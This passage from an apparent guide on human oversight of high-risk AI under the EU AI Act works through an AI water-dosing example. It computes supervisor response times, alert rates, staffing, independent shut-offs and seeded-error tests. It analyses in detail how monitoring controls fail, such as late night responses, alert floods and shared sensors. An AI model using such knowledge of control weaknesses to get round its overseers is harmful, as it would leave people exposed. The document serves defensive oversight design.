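One supervisor at one screen can't be the control for all four scenarios. The calculations below cover only the 210 harmful adjustments a year, which are wrong doses of the kind in the first and third scenarios.

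### Compare response time with time to harm

Process engineers have long compared the time a process allows for responding to an alarm with the time an operator needs. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls for operators to have enough time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition escalates. Akintoye and Harrow wrote in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* that both times too often get little attention.

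Response time starts with the wrong action and ends when the correction works. For a wrong dose it has four parts:

| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A separate sensor measures the water and an alert appears | 10 |
| Diagnosis | The supervisor compares readings and decides whether the fault is real | 25 |
| Action | The supervisor orders the valve to close | 5 |
| Effect | The valve closes | 10 |
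| **Total** | | **50** |

A 50-minute response leaves 40 of the 90 minutes to spare. If the supervisor is on call at home at night and needs 45 minutes to reach a secure terminal, the response takes 95 minutes, and the valve closes five minutes after the water has passed it. The control then fails at night, even though the supervisor's skill and the equipment are the same.

Several mistakes can make a late response seem fast enough. A team that starts the clock at the alert leaves out the first 10 minutes. Average times hide the difficult cases, and here a diagnosis that takes more than 65 minutes is too slow even if the supervisor starts at once. The team also needs to use the shortest plausible time to harm. If water reaches customers in 60 minutes when morning demand is heavy, the margin shrinks from 40 minutes to 10.

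The intervention must also act on whatever is about to cause the harm. Correcting the dose after 40 minutes would protect only the water treated from then on. The water badly dosed during those 40 minutes would already be in the pipe, so the supervisor also closes the valve.

Designers can also change the order of the steps. If the on-call supervisor closes the valve first and diagnoses the fault afterwards, the response takes 10 + 45 + 5 + 10 = 70 minutes, which is again within the time available. Every false alert then causes an interruption, so this order is practical only if false alerts are rare.

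### Choose measures that fit each scenario

The draft standard's three categories, taken in the ordinary sense of their names, suit different kinds of harm.

**Retrospective review** happens after the outputs have taken effect. It suits harm that builds up slowly or can be undone, and errors that only show as a pattern. An engineer who compares a month of doses across all 40 stations could find a slow drift that isn't visible in any single reading. But the review comes too late for errors that do their damage before it takes place. A weekly check could find a wrong dose up to a week after people drank the water, although engineers could still use the finding to improve the alert.

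In **alert-triggered intervention**, supervisors can do other work until they receive an alert. It suits faults that a sensor or rule can detect and that leave time to respond, such as the single wrong dose. It misses faults that don't trigger an alert. As with Waymo's cars, the alert should not depend on the AI system's own judgment, so the utility uses a separate sensor further along the pipe.

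**Continuous monitoring** means that a person watches the system the whole time. It suits short, dangerous periods and conditions that an experienced person would recognise but nobody has managed to write a rule for. The utility could use it during storms and for the first days after a software update. The person will miss faults that the screen doesn't show, and vigilance research suggests that they will also miss many visible ones during long, quiet shifts.

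| Scenario | Time to harm | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| One badly wrong dose | 90 minutes | Alert-triggered intervention, backed by an automatic shut-off |
| Slow drift in the doses | Months | Retrospective review |
| Unfamiliar water in a storm | 90 minutes | Continuous monitoring for as long as the storm lasts, plus alerts |
| Pump starts on an open pipe | Seconds | A lock on the pump's power supply that the technician sets |

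Someone has to be responsible for each measure. The provider can build the sensor, the alert and the valve control, but only the utility can put enough people in the control room. If the provider's safety case assumes four supervisors, the provider has to state that in its instructions.

### When no person could react in time

The technician at the open pipe has only seconds, and no alert or extra training will make a supervisor fast enough to intervene in that time. It would therefore be false to claim that a supervisor is the control. The team has several honest alternatives.

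The organization can lengthen the time to harm. A holding tank would delay the water, and a cap on how much the dose can change in one adjustment would make a large error take several steps. The organization can also make the action wait for approval, which is reasonable for a pump restart that happens twice a week but unworkable for 11,520 doses a day. Its other options are to install an automatic barrier or to leave that function out of the AI system's control.

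A barrier's effectiveness depends on its separation from the system it guards against. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that Recital 73 of the AI Act calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The technician's lock is such a constraint because it cuts the power regardless of what the software commands. A software check for technicians within the same AI system would be much weaker.

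In these cases, people do their work beforehand, by setting limits and checking that the barrier works. AESIA advises that, other things being equal, the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding the checks and governance need to be. A function that acts too fast for a person to correct should therefore get more testing than one that a person can correct.

### How many harmful doses get through

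At the dosing stations, the separate sensor raises an alert for 95% of harmful doses, and supervisors correct 90% of those in time. Together, the sensor and supervisors prevent 85.5% of harmful doses (0.95 × 0.90).

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Adjustments | 4,204,800 |
| Harmful adjustments | 210 |
| Harmful, with no alert | 10.5 |
| Harmful, with an alert but no correction in time | 20 |
| Reaching customers if supervisors are the only control | about 30 |
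| Reaching customers with an independent shut-off that catches 99% of these | about 0.3 |

Even with a supervisor who succeeds nine times out of ten, thirty harmful events a year is more than one every two weeks. The shut-off, a device that measures the water near the valve and closes the valve automatically, reduces this to about one event every three years. Most of the safety then comes from a machine, but the supervisors still matter. Without them, all 210 events would reach the shut-off, and about two a year would get through.

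The 90% figure is an assumption, and an optimistic one given how widely results vary in studies of flagged problems. If supervisors corrected only half of the alerted faults, about 110 harmful doses a year would get past them, and 1.1 of those would also get past the shut-off. The utility has to test the figure before relying on it.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which covers chemical plants and similar sites where an operator must respond to an alarm, supports caution. It places an arrangement that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten in a low-integrity class. Anyone who claims a larger reduction must treat the sensor, alarm, operator and final device together as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard. The water supervisors cut harmful events from 210 to 30, a factor of about seven, so they fall within the low-integrity class.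 A claim that they stop 95% of harmful doses would mean a factor of 20, which is above the limit for that class. The shut-off would have to be engineered to a standard that supports its factor of 100.

The multiplication also depends on independence:

- Each adjustment has the same chance of being harmful, whatever happened to the one before. In reality, a broken sensor could produce a run of bad doses.
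- Supervisors are equally likely to correct every alerted fault, even if several arrive together or the fault is unusually hard to recognise.
- The shut-off is as likely to catch a dose that the alert and the supervisor have missed as any other.

The estimate depends most on the last assumption. Suppose the shut-off and the alert shared a sensor, and sensor failure accounted for one in ten of the doses that reach the shut-off. The shut-off would miss all three of those doses each year and 1% of the rest, so about 3.3 harmful doses would get through, eleven times the original estimate. The shut-off therefore needs its own sensor, power supply and logic, and preferably a different method of measurement.

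No standard settles whether 0.3 events a year is acceptable. The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels. That decision would depend heavily on how many people each station serves and how ill they would become.

### Keep the alerts few enough to investigate

Suppose the sensor also raises a false alert for 1% of harmless adjustments. Harmless adjustments are so common that even this low rate produces about 115 false alerts a day, compared with 0.55 real ones. Only about 1 alert in 210 is real, so a supervisor who dismissed every alert as false would be right more than 99% of the time.

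The usual industrial benchmark would not reveal the problem. The reference guide on alarms is *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the guide recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The water network averages one every 12 minutes, which is within the guide's limit for steady operation, but each alert takes 25 minutes to diagnose. Diagnosing all of them takes 48 staff hours a day, half as much as approving every adjustment.

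Supervisors might learn to dismiss false alerts faster, but they could then dismiss a real alert just as fast, because they can't tell whether an alert is real until they have looked at it.

Reducing the false alert rate to 0.1% would bring alerts down to about 12 a day, of which 1 in 22 would be real, and diagnosing them would take five hours. However, a less sensitive alert usually misses more faults. If the share of harmful doses that trigger an alert fell from 95% to 85%, about 49 harmful doses a year would get past the supervisors instead of 30. That may still be a good trade if people take each alert more seriously, but only a test with the utility's own staff can show whether it is. Using a better sensor, or requiring two sensors to agree before an alert is raised, might avoid the trade-off.

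Removing the most frequent alarms is often the quickest improvement. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group that works on human performance, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity and one went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The average rate, which had been one alarm a minute, fell by 26% but was still far above the benchmark.

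An average alarm rate is a poor guide to the worst hour. An alarm flood is a rate of alarms beyond what an operator can manage, and IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. At Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift. HPOG warns that operators who face even ten alarms a minute in an emergency will soon abandon the alarm list.

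In the water network, a storm could trigger alerts at all 40 stations at once. Each supervisor could begin two diagnoses within the 40 spare minutes, so a team of four would reach only eight stations in time. The utility needs a plan for this, such as a single alert covering all the stations with the same symptom and a single command to close their valves.

It also helps to decide what happens when an alert goes unanswered. The valve takes ten minutes to close, so it must start closing within 80 minutes of the wrong dose, or 70 minutes of the alert. A timer could start closing it 60 minutes after the alert if nobody has responded. By the do-nothing test, this puts the supervisor in the loop for that water, because the water reaches nobody unless a person clears the alert. The timer does not help if the supervisor wrongly dismisses the alert as false, and the figure of 30 events a year does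 not include any benefit from the timer.

### How many stations one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined "fan-out" as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a supervisor must spend on the robot before leaving it again. A robot that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of help has a fan-out of 25 ÷ 5, or five robots per person.

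With the 1% false alert rate, each water station raises an alert about every 500 minutes. Diagnosis takes 25 of those minutes, and the station runs without attention for the other 475. One person can therefore supervise 500 ÷ 25, or 20 stations (the fan-out), so two people working without a break could just about cover all 40. This matches the 48 hours of diagnosis a day.

Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction effort rises as one person takes on more robots, partly because they have to remember what each one was doing. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues tested the two most common versions of the formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, and found that both overestimate it. They distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person believes it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, and the wider the gap between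 belief and ability, the further the team falls short of that limit.

The formula also measures productivity, which is what a delivery robot loses while it waits for help. A dosing station that waits may be sending bad water towards a town, so the utility needs to know how often an alert would wait longer than the 40 spare minutes. Erlang C, a standard queueing formula from telephone exchanges, gives an estimate if alerts arrive at random and diagnosis times vary widely around 25 minutes. About 9% of alerts would wait too long with three supervisors on duty, and under 1% with four. Three would be a poor choice, because the calculation allows supervisors to fail on only 10% of alerted faults, and delay alone would use up almost all of that allowance.

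Four supervisors around the clock work 96 staff hours a day, the same time it would take to approve every adjustment, so supervision saves no labour at a 1% false alert rate. It does use the time better, because supervisors would spend 25 minutes on each suspicious dose instead of 30 seconds on every dose. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, two supervisors would be enough, with about one alert in a thousand waiting too long. The example keeps the 1% rate and four supervisors per shift until the utility can show that its alerts have improved.

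Rules for water plants mostly concern who will respond to an alarm. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires a plant that runs unattended to have alarms for a failed chemical feeder and for a feed above or below the desired range. The plant's operations manual must identify primary and secondary responders, and the supplier must designate standby operators and have someone visit the site daily. Naming a secondary responder takes little effort and provides backup if the primary responder doesn't answer the phone.

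### Define the interventions and the safe state

The draft standard's contents list has headings for four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three words also appear in Article 14. All four need a concrete meaning for each system, because a word that suits a recommendation on a screen may not suit a pump.

| Function | What it could mean at a dosing station |
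|---|---|
| Disregard | Take the station off AI control and set the dose by hand |
| Override | Replace the system's dose with the supervisor's |
| Reverse | Flush the badly dosed water out of the pipe before it reaches the valve |
| Safe state | Close the valve and supply customers from stored water |

In this example, the AI system adjusts the dose again five minutes after a supervisor overrides it and could restore the error, so the supervisor's dose must hold until a person releases it. Reversing a dose also can't undo exposure for people who have already drunk the water.

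A safe state is one in which the system can stop or wait without causing harm, and switching off the software may not produce one. At a water treatment plant, the dosing pump might keep running at the last dose, which may be wrong, or stop and let untreated water through. The stop button therefore has to close the valve as well as switch off the software. It should work even when the AI system has frozen or the network connection is down. Wisconsin requires manual override of all treatment plant functions and battery backup for the control systems.

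Most safe states are safe only for a limited time. The utility has enough stored water to supply a station's customers for eight hours. After that, the closed valve endangers hospitals, firefighters and others. The plan needs a next step before the eight hours are up, such as running the station by hand. If neighbouring stations share a reservoir, stopping several at once shortens the time for all of them, so the screen should show how much time is left. A supervisor who fears causing a shortage will hesitate to press the button, and knowing that six hours remain makes the decision easier.

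Restarting deserves as much thought as stopping. The valve should open again only after someone has tested the water and found the cause of the fault, or has at least put the station under manual control.

### Keep supervising separate from operating

The utility already has operators who refill chemical tanks, repair pumps and keep the water flowing, and it would be natural to give them the AI alerts too. Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. One person can have a role in both layers, as the driver of the automated vehicle does.

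If the water utility combined the roles, an operator in the middle of a pump repair would not start a diagnosis at once, and a long enough delay would use up the 40 spare minutes. Operators also have a reason not to close a valve if managers judge them by continuity of supply. The supervisors should therefore have no repair duties on a supervision shift and be able to close a valve without asking the operators. Their managers should not count a justified stop against them.

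Faas and colleagues summarise earlier research that gives four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own actions (which includes not being too tired to do the job), and suitable motives. The repair duties could reduce the overseer's attention and the supply target could distort their motives, and a better screen would not solve either problem.

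Separation can also cause problems. Gaube and colleagues applied their design template to a hiring system and found that two formally designated overseers risked each leaving responsibility to the other. In the control room, each alert should go to one named supervisor, and then to a second if the first does not accept it within a few minutes.

Supervisors who never operate a station will also become less familiar with how stations behave. The utility could have staff alternate weekly between the two jobs, so that they keep their skills without doing both at once. A small utility that cannot spare four people for supervision should consider a slower system, a longer pipe or a better shut-off before it adds the alerts to an operator's existing work.

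## Writing the declaration

An assessor can check a declaration only if some test or record could show it to be wrong. A team that knows exactly how its supervisors will stop a bad dose may still write only "a human monitors the system", which would be true even if someone glanced at the screen once a week. "A supervisor closes the valve within 60 minutes of an alert" is more useful because the assessor can trigger an alert and time the response.

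The water utility might be tempted to write this:

> The AI dosing system operates under human-on-the-loop oversight. Trained staff oversee it around the clock and can override or stop it. The organisational chart in Annex C shows who is responsible.

The utility could defend every word of this even if its night supervisor is on call at home, 45 minutes from a terminal, and closes the valve too late. The organisational chart doesn't help much, because it shows who reports to whom but not whether those people are awake, informed and free to act. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that have to document human oversight tend to point to such a chart and assume that is enough.

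Crick argues that control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, technology and rules, not of an override button alone. A declaration that mentions only the button therefore leaves out most of the control.

### What to put in it

The declaration should name one function, such as setting the disinfectant dose, and one risk scenario, including how long it would take to cause harm. It should also list the related risks it does not cover. Otherwise a reader may assume that a supervisor who watches for a single bad dose will also notice a slow drift over several months.

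The declaration should state **what happens if nobody acts**, which matters more than the label. If this changes over time, the declaration has to say what happens at first and what happens later. At the water stations, a dose takes effect by default, but a timer closes the valve if an alert goes unanswered.

The declaration should give the supervisors' job title, required skills and number on duty rather than their names, which go out of date. It should also describe their authority specifically enough to settle a dispute during a shift. For example, "may close any valve without asking" is better than "has appropriate authority".

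The declaration should state which signals supervisors see and what they will miss. At the water stations, 5% of harmful doses raise no alert, so supervisors in the control room will miss them however diligent they are.

The deadline in the declaration should run from an event that staff can see. At the water stations, it runs from the alert, and supervisors have 60 minutes to act before the timer closes the valve.

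**Interventions, safe state and absence.** The declaration needs to include a physical description of each control and the time limit for the safe state. Its arrangements for absence need to cover breaks, sickness and alerts that the first supervisor doesn't accept.

**The success rate.** Without this figure nobody can calculate how much risk remains. The team can work backwards from the risk it is prepared to accept. Suppose the provider and the utility agree that at most 0.5 harmful doses a year may reach customers, or one every two years. The shut-off catches 99% of what reaches it, so at most 50 harmful doses a year may get past the supervisors. There are 210 in all, so the alert and the supervisors together have to stop 160, or 76%. The alert flags 95%, which means:

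required success rate = 0.76 ÷ 0.95 = 0.80

The supervisors therefore have to correct at least 80% of the flagged doses in time. The utility assumes they will correct 90%, which leaves a small margin. In the study of manipulative web designs, the best result for problems that the agent flagged was 82%. The requirement also depends heavily on how reliable the shut-off is. If the shut-off caught 98% instead of 99%, only 25 harmful doses a year could get past the supervisors, who would then have to correct 93% of the flagged ones, more than the utility assumes.

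The declaration should give both the expected rate and the minimum, and state whether they come from a test or an assumption.

The declaration should name the person who accepts the remaining risk, and that person should have the power to refuse it. The conditions for suspending the system should be facts that a shift leader can establish without a meeting, because managers in the middle of an incident have many reasons to keep the system running.

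### A specimen for the water network

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Every disinfectant dose that the AI system sets at the 40 stations |
| Risk | A wrong dose harms people who drink the water. Time to harm: 90 minutes. Slow drift and pump starts have separate controls |
| If nobody acts | The dose takes effect. If a dose triggers an alert and no supervisor responds within 60 minutes, the valve starts to close automatically |
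| Supervisors | Four in the control room on every shift, qualified in water treatment, with no repair duties. Each may close any valve without asking |
| Signals | A separate sensor raises an alert within 10 minutes of a wrong dose. It flags 95% of harmful doses |
| Deadline | Clear the alert or order the valve to close within 60 minutes of the alert |
| Interventions | Close the valve; set a dose by hand, which holds until a person releases it; flush the pipe |
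| Safe state | Valve closed and customers supplied from storage, for eight hours at most. Before then, the station starts running by hand |
| Absence | An alert passes to a second supervisor after five minutes. A reserve supervisor covers sickness |
| Success rate | Expected: 90% of flagged harmful doses corrected in time. Minimum: 80%. Both are assumptions until the utility has tested its staff |
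| Remaining risk | About 30 harmful doses a year get past the supervisors, and about 0.3 get past the shut-off as well. Limit: 0.5. Accepted by the operations director, with date and signature |
| Suspension | Stations go to hand-set doses if fewer than four supervisors are on duty, a sensor or shut-off fails, a test shows a success rate below 80%, or nobody has retested the control after a software update |

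The rows depend on each other, so anyone who changes one has to recalculate the others. If heavy morning demand brought the water to customers in 60 minutes, a valve closed by the timer would shut 80 minutes after the wrong dose, 20 minutes too late.

The last row also needs checking, because dosing 40 stations by hand when supervisors are off sick could easily take more people than the plan it replaces. Manual dosing works here only if a hand-set dose can safely stay in place for hours, which the utility would have to confirm for its own water.

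### Where the statement goes under the AI Act

The complete declaration belongs in the provider's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include detailed information about the oversight measures that Article 14 requires and an assessment of those measures. An assessment has to give reasons, so "the operator can press stop" would be a poor one even if the button works. The documentation must also contain test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

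Under Annex IV, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it meets the requirements. The standard on human oversight is still in draft, so providers should expect to write this description. Smaller companies may provide simplified documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation, shows that the EU extended this option to small mid-cap companies. Companies that choose it must use a form that the Commission is to produce.

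The figures for success and remaining risk come from the provider's risk management. The rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page require the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. A declaration that relies on a supervisor should therefore explain why the provider couldn't eliminate the risk through design. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, points out in its guidance on risk management that the provider may not put the system on the market if the remaining risk is still unacceptable after these steps.

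Article 9 also requires tests of the AI system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but it does not mention the supervisor's performance. However, if a provider can call the risk acceptable only when the supervisor succeeds 80% of the time, that percentage is part of the provider's safety case. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) supports this reading because it treats oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify.

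The deployer receives the declaration through the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and must set out the oversight measures and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. The deployer may never see the technical documentation, so a staffing assumption that appears only there may not reach the people who have to meet it.

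Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement the oversight measures and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. A welfare office that uses AI to award social aid would have to write an assessment, send the results to the authority and update it when the facts change. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, so the water utility would not have to do this.

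The water system also isn't entered in the EU's database of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 49* page shows that critical infrastructure systems go into a national register instead. Article 49 doesn't specify what that register must contain and doesn't require it to be public. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for its prototype database advises providers of safety components for the water supply to contact their national authorities.

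### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

Article 14(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to identify all the oversight measures, including those it leaves to the deployer. In the water network, the provider builds the equipment, from the sensor to the stop function, and the utility provides the four supervisors and gives them their training and authority.

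The provider and the utility are both responsible for the success rate. The provider has to assume a figure before it can sell the system, but only the utility can measure how its own staff perform. The provider should therefore state the figure in the instructions and ask the utility to confirm it, so that the provider also learns of a bad result.

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the instructions but may organise its own resources to do so. The utility can choose eight-hour or twelve-hour shifts, or employ a contractor, but it probably cannot run the control room with two supervisors when the instructions require four.

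Article 26 doesn't specifically address a deployer that can't find enough staff. In practice, the deployer has to reduce its use of the system until its staff can cover it. At the 1% false alert rate, two supervisors could not keep up with 40 stations. According to the queueing formula from the design stage, two supervisors with ten stations under AI control would leave under 1% of alerts waiting too long, which is about as good as four supervisors with 40 stations. Halving the staff therefore means cutting the number of stations under AI control by three quarters, because a small team copes less well when alerts arrive together.

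If a utility follows the instructions in full and four supervisors still can't keep up, the instructions are at fault. A deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk in the Act's sense must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. But a utility that puts two people on a job for four is breaking the instructions, and it can't hold the provider responsible for the problem.

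Providers are partly responsible if they require more supervision than a deployer can supply. Article 9 requires them to consider the knowledge and training they can expect of the deployer, and the probable context of use. A company that sells mainly to small towns knows that few of them can have four water specialists on duty every night. Requiring four supervisors in the manual would do more to protect the company than to keep the water safe. The company would do better to describe a second configuration that a small utility can staff, with fewer stations or a longer delay before the water reaches anyone, and to calculate the remaining risk for that too.

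A deployer that prefers its own solution, such as a second AI system to sort the alerts, should first get the provider's written agreement, because the provider's risk assessment doesn't cover the change. If the change amounts to a substantial modification, the deployer becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the documentation. Since July 2026, Article 25 has expressly required the original provider to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes.

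### The documents that Spain's agency lists

AESIA lists 32 documents that may help to show compliance with Article 14. Most concern other requirements, such as data or cybersecurity, and the manuals for monitoring them. The last four deal directly with the choice between in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight:

| Document | Written by |
|---|---|
| A statement of whether the system is in-the-loop or on-the-loop in this use, with an explanation | Deployer |
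| The governance procedure that goes with that arrangement | Deployer |
| Manuals for the mechanisms that make the arrangement possible | Provider |
| Manuals for the mechanism or procedure that interrupts the system | Provider |

The deployer's statement is a good idea because it forces the organisation that runs the system to commit itself. However, the guide lets the deployer choose the arrangement, whereas Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the measures in advance. The two are compatible only if the deployer chooses among arrangements that the provider's instructions allow. A hospital could not use its own statement, however well written, to justify switching an insulin system from approval of each dose to live supervision against those instructions.

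AESIA describes these four documents without mentioning a response deadline, a number of staff or a success rate, so an organisation could produce all four without making a claim that a test could contradict. The specimen's rows would fit fairly easily into the first two documents. Because the agency advises against on-the-loop oversight, a Spanish deployer that chooses it has good reason to include them there.

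### Management standards and public registers

Organisations already publish or certify other statements about AI oversight, but these are a poor substitute for the declaration. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls the organisation has decided to apply and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. An entry such as "processes for responsible use: applied", with a reference to an internal procedure, helps an auditor find the procedure but doesn't show whether the night shift can close a valve in time. A certificate under the standard covers the organisation's management system, not the safety of a particular product.

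DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) lists a draft of more specific international guidance, titled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", which was open for comment until 16 February 2026. As guidance, it will presumably recommend practices rather than set requirements that an auditor could certify.

Public registers at least describe individual systems, but the EU database has no field for human oversight, according to the list on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page. Readers can find the oversight measures only in the instructions for use, which providers do not upload for systems in law enforcement, migration or border control. Public authorities that deploy a system add a summary of their fundamental rights assessment, but it might not mention the supervisor.

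The UK gives human oversight a more visible place in the records that central government departments must publish about their algorithmic tools. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* divides each record into two tiers. According to OPSI, the OECD's public sector innovation observatory, the first tier briefly explains how and why the organisation uses the tool. The second has five categories, one of which covers the wider decision-making process and human oversight. The Dutch government similarly asks public bodies to describe human intervention in its algorithm register.

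Both formats are clearly better than a database with no such field, but the inadequate paragraph about the water utility would fit either of them, because an organisation can describe its oversight under a heading without giving any figures. In March 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service evaluated how well the published records increase public understanding and trust. That is useful to know about a transparency scheme, but a record can increase trust without being accurate.

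Waymo has said publicly, though not in a register, that it has one remote assistant for every 43 cars. A reader can tell from this ratio that nobody is watching each car. The ratio doesn't show how quickly the assistants respond or how often they are right, so it would fill one row of the specimen and leave the success rate blank.

A public version of a declaration could safely include most of the specimen. Details that would help an attacker, such as which sensor failure stops the alerts, can appear only in the version for authorities. Keeping the deadline, the number of supervisors and the success rate secret seems much harder to justify.

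### Penalties for incorrect information

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* reproduces the Act's penalty rules as amended in 2026. An organisation that answers a request from an authority or a notified body with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €20 million, and a small software company with a turnover of €40 million up to €400,000.

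A correct answer can still be "incomplete". If an authority asks how the water utility supervises its system at night, "a qualified supervisor is on call" may be correct, but it leaves out the 45-minute journey that makes the control fail.

This penalty applies only to replies to authorities, but a false statement in a manual that no authority has asked about may lead to a larger fine. Instructions that overstate the supervision fail Article 13's requirement to be "correct", and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The same limit applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26, for example by declaring four supervisors and employing two. Breaches of Article 27 don't carry these fines, although national penalties can cover any infringement of the Act.

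These are maximums. Authorities must consider the harm, whether the organisation acted intentionally or negligently, how far it cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself. Each member state also decides how far it will fine public authorities, which matters for water because many utilities belong to a town or region. The underlying duties for systems like the water network start on 2 December 2027, so organisations have time to correct what they have already written.

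Labelling untested figures as assumptions reduces the risk considerably. A utility that presents an untested 90% as its supervisors' success rate is giving the authority misleading information. It can avoid this by stating that the 90% is an assumption and giving the date by which it will have test results, so that the authority knows when to ask again.

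## Testing supervisors and stop functions before use

The water utility has declared that its supervisors will correct at least 80% of flagged harmful doses in time, but it has not yet tested this. The most direct test uses seeded errors, which are faults that testers plant to see whether supervisors notice and correct them.

### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check oversight against Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to ask whether supervisors know about automation bias, have had training and have a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can run an empirical test, in which supervisors monitor the system for a set time and the researchers record whether the supervisors detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly.

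A checklist takes little effort, and auditors are used to working with one. But a control can meet every item and still not work. For example, a night supervisor who lives 45 minutes from a terminal could pass all three items above. A longer list would help, but Langer and colleagues point out that it could grow without end, since each requirement can be divided into more specific ones, such as a maximum time on duty.

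An empirical test measures what someone using the checklist only assumes, but it is much more demanding. Planning the test and interpreting its results require a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, and findings from one workplace may not hold in another.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test if the checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss the worst cases, because an ineffective control can clearly pass a checklist. It seems better to choose the method by how much the safety case relies on the supervisor. The organisation needs an empirical test if the remaining risk would be unacceptable without the supervisor, but a checklist may be enough if the supervisor is only an extra precaution.

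Neither method has a set pass mark. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and in 2026 Gaube and colleagues still found the criteria hard to operationalise. The draft European standard on oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, but the clause is less than a page long, according to DIN's contents list.

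An organisation can derive its own pass mark from the risk it will accept, as the utility did with its 80%. Such a pass mark works for doses because people can agree on which doses are wrong. To seed unfair hiring decisions, however, a tester must first choose a definition of fairness, and several common definitions can't all be satisfied at once.

### Choose realistic faults and hide their timing

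The testers first need a catalogue of realistic faults, drawn from the utility's own sensor failures, incidents at other plants and the provider's tests. They then pick faults from it at random, in roughly the proportions they expect in use. Picking by hand is risky because the average result depends heavily on which faults are in the sample.

The catalogue of faults will be incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible failure of an AI agent in advance, because developers build agents to work flexibly in many contexts. A dosing system has a much narrower job, but passing the test still covers only the kinds of fault that the testers thought of. A particularly dangerous kind of fault needs its own test. If 3 of 29 seeded errors involve a storm, the result provides very little evidence about storms.

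During testing, supervisors should work with the real screens for a full shift, with the usual number of colleagues, both by day and at night. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight have used artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. A short quiz on screenshots would also be an artificial task, and its score would be only a proxy for how well supervisors oversee the system.

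The utility can create realistic conditions before launch by running the AI system in parallel with its existing operators. The operators keep setting the real doses, so the AI system's doses never reach the drinking water. The supervisors watch the AI system's doses as if they were taking effect. The separate sensor produces its ordinary false alerts, and the testers add false readings to the display for each seeded error.

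Supervisors should know that a test is under way during these weeks, but not when the errors will come or how many to expect. The number should vary from shift to shift, and some shifts should have none. Otherwise, people will relax once they have caught the error they were expecting.

The network can expect about 0.55 flagged harmful doses a day, so seeding 29 errors at that rate would take 53 days. Seeding an average of one per eight-hour shift would cut this to about ten days, or 928 staff hours for a team of four. But then one alert in 39 would be serious instead of one in 210, which would make the supervisors' job easier than it will be in use. The utility should therefore spread the errors over as long a test as it can staff.

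### Decide what counts as a success

A seeded error counts as corrected only if a supervisor orders the right valve to close within 60 minutes of the alert. A supervisor who corrects the dose but leaves the bad water in the pipe fails. A supervisor who leaves the alert until the timer closes the valve also fails, even though the timer would have protected the customers.

The testers should write these rules down before they start. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, calls for a documented test plan that includes the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. The guidance covers people who review AI decisions, but the same plan suits a control room.

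The plan should also limit needless stops. A supervisor who closed the valve at every alert would score 100% but shut down stations 115 times a day. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a related problem. Participants in a simulated screening task found more targets when researchers inserted fake targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to 20%. Participants had therefore become more willing to raise an alarm without getting better at telling targets from harmless images.

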